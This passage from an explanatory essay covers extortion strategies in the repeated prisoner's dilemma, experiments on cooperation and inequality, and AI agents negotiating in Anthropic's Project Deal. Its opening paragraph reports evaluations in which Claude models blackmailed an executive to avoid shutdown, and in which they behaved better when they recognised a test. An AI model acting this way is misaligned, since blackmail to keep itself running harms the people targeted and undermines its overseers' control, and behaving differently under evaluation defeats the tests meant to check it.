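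Some models also seem to have treated the situation as a test. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being evaluated. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never used blackmail in these tests. But it often recognised tests as tests, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, it misbehaved more often in some tests. Its low blackmail rate may therefore be partly due to its recognising the tests, and does not establish how it would behave if it believed a shutdown was real.

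## Can a player extort its partner in repeated dealings?

The gang in the shopkeeper example has to state its threat, but a party that deals with the same partner many times can apply unstated pressure through its pattern of cooperation. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found simple strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player claim an unfair share of the gains, whatever the other player does. According to *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014), researchers had until then commonly accepted that no such strategy existed.

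### A fixed ratio of gains

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. The extortioner takes only the last round into account. Its chance of cooperating in the next round depends on which of four outcomes occurred:

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Change from last round | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
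|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperating in the last round counts as 1 and defecting as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. The proof takes three steps:

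1. Over a long game, the changes cancel out. The extortioner's chance of cooperating always lies between 0 and 1, so the changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction. Their average over thousands of rounds is therefore close to zero.
2. In every row, the last column is 26 times the third. Its average must also be close to zero.
3. That average is the extortioner's average payoff minus 1, less three times the partner's average payoff minus 1. If it is zero, then

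extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

This argument holds however the partner chooses its moves, so a partner with a longer memory cannot escape the relation. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) prove the general case this way in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's own proof expressed the average payoffs through determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables. One column of these tables depends only on the extortioner's strategy. If the extortioner matches that column to the right combination of payoffs, the determinant is zero and the relation follows, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

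The extortioner can choose a factor other than 3, and it can react more or less strongly to each round without changing the relation. Dividing the last column by 13 instead of 26 gives probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0, which still enforce a factor of 3. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) gives the general formulas, which also cover strategies that fix the partner's payoff outright. A player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the same four outcomes holds the partner's average at 2, whatever the partner does. That partner has nothing to gain by cooperating, so a player who wants cooperation has to let the partner share in the gains, as the extortioner does.

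### Why a self-interested partner gives in

These are the long-run averages when the partner cooperates at random in a given share of rounds and the extortioner uses a factor of 3:

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In 50% of rounds | In 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | In 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

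The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it earns the most by always cooperating. Suppose it has always cooperated and then defects once. If the extortioner cooperates in that round, the partner gets 5 instead of 3. But the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2 and recovers only gradually, so the partner loses about 2.45 over the following rounds. If the extortioner defects in that round, the partner gains 1 by defecting too but later loses about 1.91.

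The partner doesn't have to work this out. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) consider a partner that keeps changing its strategy in any way that raises its own average payoff. They prove that, with payoffs like these, the partner always ends up cooperating in every round, whatever strategy it starts with. Chen and Zinger had proved this for games in which later rounds count as much as earlier ones, and Miyagawa and colleagues extended it to games in which later rounds count for less.

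Whether this kind of extortion is coercion depends on the baseline, meaning what the two players would otherwise have done. A partner that always cooperates with the extortioner gets 0.91 more than under mutual defection and 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation. The extortioner is therefore making a threat if the two would otherwise have cooperated, but only a poor offer if they would otherwise have defected.

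### Why extortion does not take over

If both players use an extortion factor of 3, each one's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so two extortioners each earn only 1.

Extortion can spread only so far by imitation, because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other and then earn little. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which individuals copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try new ones. In large populations, extortion was never the most common strategy, but it helped cooperation get started. Extortioners could replace unconditional defectors by chance, and more cooperative strategies could then replace the extortioners. Extortion persisted only in very small populations, of up to about ten with the values they used, where earning more than one's few rivals matters more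 than earning a lot.

Extortioners do not meet each other if they all belong to one group, such as sellers, that deals only with another, such as buyers. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two species, hosts and the organisms living inside them, that adapted at different speeds. The faster side gained at first by adjusting to its partners. In the long run the slower side learned to extort and, in one set of simulations, took more than 90% of the surplus on average. An extortioner's advantage lasts only if it keeps to its rule. Once its partners always cooperate, it could earn more by always defecting, but they would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

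The relation also depends on conditions that real dealings may not meet:

- **Accurate observation.** If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse, Hao and colleagues show that an extortioner can still gain more than its partner from any improvement, but can no longer be sure of earning more overall.
- **Enough rounds.** Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, show that extortion strategies exist only if the chance of another round is high enough. With the payoffs used here, a formula in the paper by Miyagawa and colleagues rules them out when that chance is one half or less.
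- **Suitable payoffs.** Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, consider games in which a lone defector and a lone cooperator together get less than two defectors do. Both players' averages can then fall below the payoff of mutual defection, and the extortioner's rule multiplies its own loss.

### People who refuse

Press and Dyson noted that a partner who understands what the extortioner is doing can refuse to cooperate. This hurts both players, but it may persuade the extortioner to accept a lower factor. The partner's choice resembles that of a responder in the ultimatum game.

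Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two of the four programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning that they always returned cooperation, forgave some defections and let the partner earn at least as much as they did. A person facing any of the programs could expect to earn the most by always cooperating. The table compares what each program would earn per round in a long game against someone who did so with what it actually earned:

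| Program | If people always cooperated | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Extortion, factor 1.5 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 30.0 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 30.0 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 facing a generous one. Over the whole game, people earned an average of €7.65 against the stronger extortionate program and €16.78 against the more generous of the generous programs, not counting a €10 fee for taking part.

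Refusing to cooperate hurt the extortioner more than the person who refused. Against the stronger extortion program, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost about 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. In a reanalysis of an experiment of this kind, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that always cooperating gives the fairest result against a generous program but the most unequal one against an extortioner.

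But people could have behaved this way without wanting to punish anyone. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program cooperated and 22% after it defected. Someone who copies the opponent's last move will settle into mutual cooperation with a generous program and mutual defection with an extortionate one.

### Playing against a known machine

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that people in the earlier experiment had too little time to learn, and that people might play differently if they knew their opponent was a computer. They had 256 students play 60 or 500 rounds against either the stronger extortion program or the more generous one, and told only some of them that the opponent was a computer.

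Extortion earned more than generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were facing a computer. In that case, the extortion program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program averaged 2.26. When people knew but played only 60 rounds, neither program had an advantage. When people did not know, the generous program earned more over both 60 and 500 rounds.

Among people who knew they were playing a program and faced its extortion strategy for 500 rounds, cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the program earned an average of 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. People who know they face a machine may care less about unfair treatment, and they can't expect to shame it into changing. They also need time to discover that cooperating earns them more, because the program's responses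 are partly random.

People cooperated about as often with the generous program (65% of rounds) as with the extortionate one (68%), although always cooperating with the generous program would have given both sides 3 points per round. Besides showing that people gave in to extortion, the comparison suggests that some took advantage of the generous program or never learned how to do well against it. The fixed relations between the payoffs imply that people earned about 1.65 points per round against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

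### Power over the partner

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played against each other and some had more power than others. In each group, one player (the "double player") played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners for 60 rounds. Twenty-nine of the 46 groups also had a spare partner. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap an active partner for the spare, and the person left out earned nothing for the next ten rounds.

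This option raised the double players' average from 20.7 to 24.3 cents per game played. Their partners' average hardly changed, at 18.8 cents without the option and 19.4 with it. Double players replaced 51% of the partners who had cooperated half the time or less, but only 17% of those who had cooperated more. A partner who refused to cooperate therefore risked getting nothing, which is worse than the 10 cents per round from mutual defection. In the 2014 experiment, no program could impose this risk on a person who refused to cooperate.

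Hilbe and colleagues counted double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for those partners. Thirteen of the 29 double players with the replacement option met this definition, compared with one of the 17 without it. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while in the other groups with the option both sides averaged 22.1.

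That comparison probably overstates what extortion earned. A double player with compliant partners is more likely to be counted as an extortioner, because the classification depends partly on how much the partners cooperated. The effect of the replacement option is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing all the double players who had the option with all who did not. Even so, more than half of those with the option did not become extortioners.

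In this experiment, a player gained power by controlling the partner's outside option. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also try to extort each other in other repeated social dilemmas. Extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts to extort made cooperation break down.

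### Rewards for coming out ahead

An extortioner may also hold out if it values out-earning its partner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs. In some pairs, one player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either player could win this bonus, and in the rest neither could.

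| | No bonus | One player can win it | Either player can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

When only one player in a pair was eligible for the €10 bonus, ten of the 18 eligible players earned the required 10% more. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players in pairs without a bonus, because their partners often refused to cooperate. With the bonus included, they earned much more. They did not become more cooperative towards the end. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour only approximated the mathematical definition of extortion.

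The bonus was also unusually large, since the average player in these pairs earned only about €9.30 from all 49 rounds. The experiment shows that a large enough prize for winning can sustain extortion, but not how small that prize could be. Extortion also made partners less willing to play again, which the payoffs don't reflect. On a scale from 1 (very willing to play with the same person again) to 7 (not at all), partners of extortioners gave an average of 5.1 when only one player could win the bonus. Partners of generous players gave an average of 2.0. Players could not leave their partners in the experiment, as people in business often can.

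Groups may encourage extortion by choosing who acts for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), subgroups elected representatives to a game in which everyone would lose money unless total contributions reached a target. Voters favoured representatives who looked after their own subgroup and left others to make up the difference. If the others refused, they risked losing their own money too.

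### A partner that does not bend

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner keeps to its rule while the partner adapts. Chen and Fu reversed this and looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable. They call these strategies unbending. One example is a generous rule under which the partner always falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner does:

3 − partner's average = 2 × (3 − extortioner's average).

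If each player enforces its own relation, the two relations together determine both payoffs:

| Extortioner's factor | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

The extortioner can raise its share by choosing a higher factor, but doing so lowers its own payoff. If it cares only about its payoff, its best choice is a factor close to 1, which gives both players the payoff of mutual cooperation.

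Holding out lowers the partner's payoff too. Against an extortioner that keeps to a factor of 3, this partner gets 1.40 per round, but it could get 1.91 by always cooperating. It loses about 0.51 in each round it holds out, and gains about 1.09 in each later round if the extortioner switches to equal terms. As in Chicken, each player would like the other to adapt. Chen and Fu also simulated games in which both players adapt, and found that even a partner that learned quickly could bring about fairness and cooperation, as long as it stayed somewhat unbending.

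This result assumes that the extortioner wants to earn as much as possible and can change. The programs in the 2014 experiment could not change, so refusing to cooperate could never win better terms from them. Becks and Milinski's extortioners could change, but the bonus gave them a reason not to. The €10 bonus was worth about 20 cents per round over 49 rounds, or 2 points on the scale used here. An extortioner using a factor of 1.5 against the partner in the table would earn about 4.5 points per round including the bonus, compared with 3 from an equal split.

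## Which strategies keep cooperation going among unequal or fallible players?

An extortioner tries to gain more than its partner. Most research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma has instead looked for strategies that do well by keeping both players cooperating. This research grew quickly after two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

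Axelrod invited academics and members of the public to send in programs that played the game with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in the second did not know how long matches would last, so they could not plan to defect at the end.

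Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that it had the highest average score without winning a single match. It can't outscore an opponent because it defects only after the opponent has defected, so the opponent finishes either level or 5 points ahead. Tit for tat did well because it earned 3 points a round with any program willing to cooperate and lost little to the others.

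This depended on who else entered. Suppose that tit for tat, a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects each play 200 rounds against the others and against a copy of themselves. These are their total scores, first with one of each and then with a second tit-for-tat entry:

| Entrants | Tit for tat | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,399 | 1,200 | 1,404 |
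| A second tit for tat joins | 1,999 | 1,800 | 1,608 |

With one of each program, the defector wins because it earns 1,000 points against the program that always cooperates, but it comes last if a second tit-for-tat entry is added. Axelrod's second tournament was more like the second case, because entrants knew that tit for tat had won before and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it.

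Chance mattered too, since some programs made random choices and Axelrod ran the second tournament only once. Knight and colleagues recovered the original code of all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The program that originally came second fell to twelfth. Its surviving code contained an error that could carry information from one match into the next. The researchers corrected the error but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

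### What one mistake does

Real players make mistakes. For example, a supplier's lorry breaks down, and the customer takes the late delivery for a breach of their agreement. Suppose players A and B are cooperating, and A defects by accident in round 2. The table compares two tit-for-tat players with two who use win-stay, lose-shift, repeating their last move if it earned 3 or 5 and switching if it earned 0 or 1.

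| Round | Both use tit for tat | Both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 2 | A defects by mistake | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | Only B defects | Both defect |
| 4 | Only A defects | Both cooperate |
| 5 | Only B defects | Both cooperate |

The tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other for the previous punishment, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player who is due to retaliate cooperates by accident, cooperation returns. If the other player defects by accident, both then defect every round and earn 1 each. In a long enough game with rare mistakes, the pair spends about a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing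 coins.

Generous tit for tat avoids this by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and it cooperates with probability *q* after a defection. If *q* is 0.3, an accidental defection leads to between two and three rounds of retaliation on average before cooperation returns. A higher *q* would restore cooperation sooner but make the strategy easier to exploit. An opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next round unless the generous player forgives it. Its expected loss is 3 × (1 − *q*), so occasional defection raises its expected score if *q* is above one-third. Below that limit, a steady defector can still outscore the generous player, earning 2.2 points a round to its 0.7 when *q* is 0.3, but it would have earned 3 by cooperating.

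Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster, after a single round of mutual defection. But it returns to cooperating after every mutual defection, even with an opponent that never cooperates. A steady defector then earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, while the player using win-stay, lose-shift earns 0 and 1. The defector averages 3 points a round, which under Axelrod's payoffs is the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, so it loses nothing by defecting. If mutual cooperation were worth 4, the defector would earn one point a round less than by cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues note that win-stay, lose-shift does well in simulated evolution only when mutual cooperation is profitable enough and the game lasts long enough. The strategy can also exploit others, because a player who uses it and defects by accident against someone who always cooperates earns 5 and keeps defecting.

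Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would turn into its opposite. The overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which came tenth, plays much like tit for tat but can escape from both alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile.

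The program that won the tournament with mistakes cooperated in only 61% of its moves, less than the average program. This does not refute the case for generosity, because two forgiving players do better together than two tit-for-tat players. But this field also included programs that defected most of the time, and forgiving those programs gains nothing. The test was somewhat unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because many entrants would have designed their programs to handle mistakes if the rules had included them.

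### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak sort most of the well-known strategies into two classes. A partner strategy earns 3 a round against a copy of itself. Against a partner strategy, no opponent can average more than 3, and an opponent that averages 3 leaves the partner with 3 as well. Generous tit for tat is a partner strategy if *q* is low enough. A steady defector earns more than a player using it, but less than the defector would have earned by cooperating. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent. Always defecting and extortion are both rival strategies.

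In a game that is expected to end, a strategy cannot belong to both classes. A partner strategy never defects first, so an opponent that defects in the opening round can take a lead and keep it. A rival strategy never cooperates first because that would carry the same risk, so two rivals defect against each other in every round. If the game never ends, the first round doesn't matter, and tit for tat meets both definitions. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for strategies that are both partners and rivals. They found some, including one they named CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. CAPRI performed very well in their simulations of evolution under a broad range of conditions.

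Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones occasionally appear. Partner strategies became common when cooperation was very profitable, the population was large, the game lasted many rounds and mistakes were rare. Rival strategies did better in small populations, for the same reason that extortion does, and in short games, where retaliation comes too late to matter. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects once against tit for tat gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next, so tit for tat is a partner strategy only if the chance of another round is above two-thirds.

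Experiments with people show similar tendencies. Hilbe and colleagues cite studies in which people cooperated more when they expected more rounds, when cooperation brought larger benefits and when mistakes were rare. They also cite a study in which people became less cooperative when they focused on their partners' payoffs.

### When one player has more to give

All these strategies rely on each player being able to hurt the other by withdrawing cooperation. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied what happens when one player has more resources or uses them better. In the two-player version of their game, the players receive 100 tokens between them each round, and each decides how many to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players split the pot equally. With a productivity of 1.6,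 a contributed token returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8.

To find out whether full contributions can last, Hauser and colleagues considered a strategy called Grim, which contributes everything until somebody fails to do so and then never contributes again. They proved that if Grim cannot sustain full contributions, no other strategy can. Let *e* be a player's tokens, *r* the player's productivity, and *w* the chance of another round. Player 1 will keep contributing everything if

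*w* × *r*2*e*2/2 ≥ (1 − *r*1/2) × *e*1.

The right-hand side is what player 1 saves in each round by keeping its tokens. On the left is what it loses in each round once player 2 stops contributing, multiplied by *w* because that loss starts one round later. The same condition must hold for player 2 with the roles reversed. Applied to the five situations in their experiment, the formula gives these results:

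| | Tokens | Productivity | Lowest chance of another round | Total gain if both give everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 60 |
| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 60 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 60 |
| Aligned: richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 75 |
| Misaligned: richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Impossible | 45 |

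In the misaligned case, each player would end the round with 72.5 tokens if both gave everything. The richer player can keep 75 by giving nothing, so the poorer player can't make full contributions worthwhile for the richer one. In the aligned case, both would end with 87.5 if they gave everything. The richer player gains less from this than the poorer one, but it also gives up little, because it gets back nearly all of each token it contributes.

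Some inequality can therefore make cooperation easier to sustain when players differ in productivity. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the division that best sustains cooperation gives the more productive player about 69 of the 100 tokens. Extreme inequality always prevents full cooperation. If the more productive player had more than about 93 tokens, the other would have too little to withhold, even in a game that never ended.

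Hauser and colleagues tested these predictions with 436 people recruited online, and 203 pairs finished at least 20 rounds. Pairs in the aligned situation contributed substantially more than those in the misaligned one and earned the largest surplus of all five groups. Most of the richer players in the aligned situation gave the same share of their tokens as their partner did, so when the partner gave all 25, they gave all 75. In the misaligned situation, many richer players gave only the same number of tokens as their partner. In 12.4% of those rounds both players gave 25, which was all of the poorer player's tokens and a third of the richer player's.

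Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the experiment with 550 people at a university in Beijing, using 48 tokens per round and the same three-to-one inequality. Pairs contributed about 70% of their tokens under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality, and about 55% under misaligned inequality. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of the aligned rounds but only 18.3% of the misaligned ones. The 55% figure is consistent with the theory, which rules out full contributions in the misaligned case but allows partial ones.

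### Disagreement about a fair contribution

The advantage of aligned inequality disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed how contributions were rewarded. In a second game, with 554 people, both players received a fixed reward of 20 tokens if their contributions reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. A flood barrier is similar, because it doesn't protect anyone until it is complete. Pairs with unequal tokens reached the threshold less often and earned a smaller surplus than equal pairs, whether or not the richer player was also the more productive one.

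The players had trouble agreeing on how much each should contribute. Suppose one player has 36 tokens, the other has 12, both are equally productive, and they need to contribute 24 in total. The richer player may think 12 each is fair, which would take everything the poorer player has. The poorer player may think each should give half of their tokens, or 18 and 6. Both splits are equilibria, because neither player gains by giving less if that means missing the reward. Tit for tat doesn't settle which split to use, since a player who gives more may let the other give less. Pairs with unequal tokens failed most often in the early rounds, before they had learned what to expect from each other.

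Wang and colleagues also tested groups of four. Aligned inequality still produced the largest surplus when returns rose in proportion to contributions, and unequal tokens still reduced the surplus when there was a threshold. But in the proportional game, aligned and misaligned groups of four contributed similar amounts, so the aligned groups had a larger surplus because their more productive players held more of the tokens, not because players were more willing to contribute.

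Players in these experiments could not choose their partners. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes earlier models and experiments in which choosing partners freely encouraged cooperation, because cooperators found each other and left defectors with one another. But people also choose partners for their wealth and productivity. A poor player who always cooperates may still end up with poor partners, so partner choice can sustain cooperation while increasing inequality.

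Groups can also punish individual members, such as with fines, instead of withdrawing cooperation from everyone. Hauser and colleagues warn that unequal groups may disagree about which rule to enforce, and that richer members could corrupt whoever enforces it. It is also hard to punish fairly without knowing how much each person has, because someone who gives all 25 of their tokens looks less generous than someone who gives 30 out of 75. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) state their finding in their title, *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*. The people punished may already be giving as much as they can.

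### What a robust strategy has to survive

Researchers call a strategy robust for different reasons. Knight and colleagues call tit for tat robust because it usually still wins Axelrod's second tournament when new opponents are added. They tested every combination of one to four newcomers, drawn from 209 strategies in a modern software library. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

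When all 209 strategies joined at once, the original entries became a minority and tit for tat no longer came near the top. Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, at sixteenth. Machine learning had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. The leading strategies cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker ones. A strategy that wins against one set of opponents may therefore do much worse against another. Borufsen's program did better than tit for tat both in the larger field and when players made mistakes, although its extra rules had earned it only third place in Axelrod's original tournament.

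A partner strategy is robust against exploiters only in the sense that no opponent can earn more from it than by cooperating. An opponent that does not care about its own earnings can still harm it, as the steady defector did by holding generous tit for tat to 0.7 points a round. Among unequal players, as in the misaligned situation, the poorer side may be unable to offer even this much deterrence.

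Biologists and mathematicians who study evolution ask whether a new strategy can take over a population that already uses another. Tit for tat is vulnerable to this even when nobody makes mistakes. In a population of tit-for-tat players, those who always cooperate earn just as much, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then move in and exploit them. Hilbe and colleagues describe a test from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin that counts a strategy as robust if no newcomer has more than a 1-in-*N* chance of taking over a population of *N* players, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. In large populations playing games without a foreseeable end, every partner strategy passes, but so do some rival strategies whose users always defect against each other.

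## What happens when AI agents of unequal ability negotiate for people?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents to negotiate deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Agents can differ in ability, which the classic models of bargaining leave out. In Rubinstein's model, the two bargainers may differ in patience, but both always find their best offer. If one side's agent is worse at finding it, that side can get a worse deal even when both sides have the same patience, information and outside options. Many of the experiments described so far could not measure this effect, because each language model bargained with a copy of itself.

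### Four markets for the same belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put stronger and weaker agents into the same market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which they received afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

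The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service. A program picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure, and could not consult the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods and money on the terms agreed in only one market, an all-Opus one, and they learned which one only after answering a survey about all four. In that market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

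Outside an experiment, people who pay for a better agent may also own better things or set their prices more carefully. Here the researchers assigned the models at random, and 28 survey respondents had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. The researchers could therefore compare the two models' results for the same person selling the same things.

### What the stronger model gained

A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus, which started at $60 and had several buyers bid the price up. Haiku started at $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

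The average differences were smaller. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once by an Opus agent and once by a Haiku agent, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. A second analysis used all 782 deals from the four markets and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05.

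The analysis assumes that the two effects simply add up. On that assumption, this is how the price of an item would differ from its price in a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | No difference | $2.45 lower |
| Opus sells | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

Each side gains by using Opus, whichever model the other side uses, but if both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price hardly changes. The better price a stronger agent gets is therefore a loss to the other party and adds nothing to the surplus. If Opus costs more to run, both sides could end up paying more for their agents and trading at almost the same price as before.

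A stronger agent could still increase the surplus by finding deals that a weaker one would miss. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in fewer than six. Some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku, for instance when an Opus agent reached a popular item first. The real market, where everyone had Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, so giving everyone the stronger model did not obviously increase trade.

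When Opus agents sold to Haiku agents, the price averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, probably because the two averages cover different items. Anthropic also notes that it assigned the models at random, but not the deals. If Opus agents were better at picking promising deals, the estimates overstate how much they gained by haggling.

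The participants were volunteers from one company, Anthropic, which sells both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. But Anthropic says its result is similar to what Zhu, Sun and colleagues concluded in 2025 about model size and negotiating ability. A larger Yale University study compared five leading models to find out which does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but Yale's announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

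### Did people notice?

People whose agents ran on Haiku got worse prices, but their survey answers hardly differed from those of people with Opus agents. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on another seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

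The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. This is weak evidence that people could not tell the difference, because the sample was so small. At least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users preferred what Opus got them, a survey of 28 people would reach that number only about half the time.

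People may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku results. Someone who wanted a particular book might be happier with the market where their agent bought it, even if another market left them $10 richer. The fairness ratings are better evidence than these preferences that people didn't notice the price differences, because the ratings cover many more deals and the two averages are almost identical.

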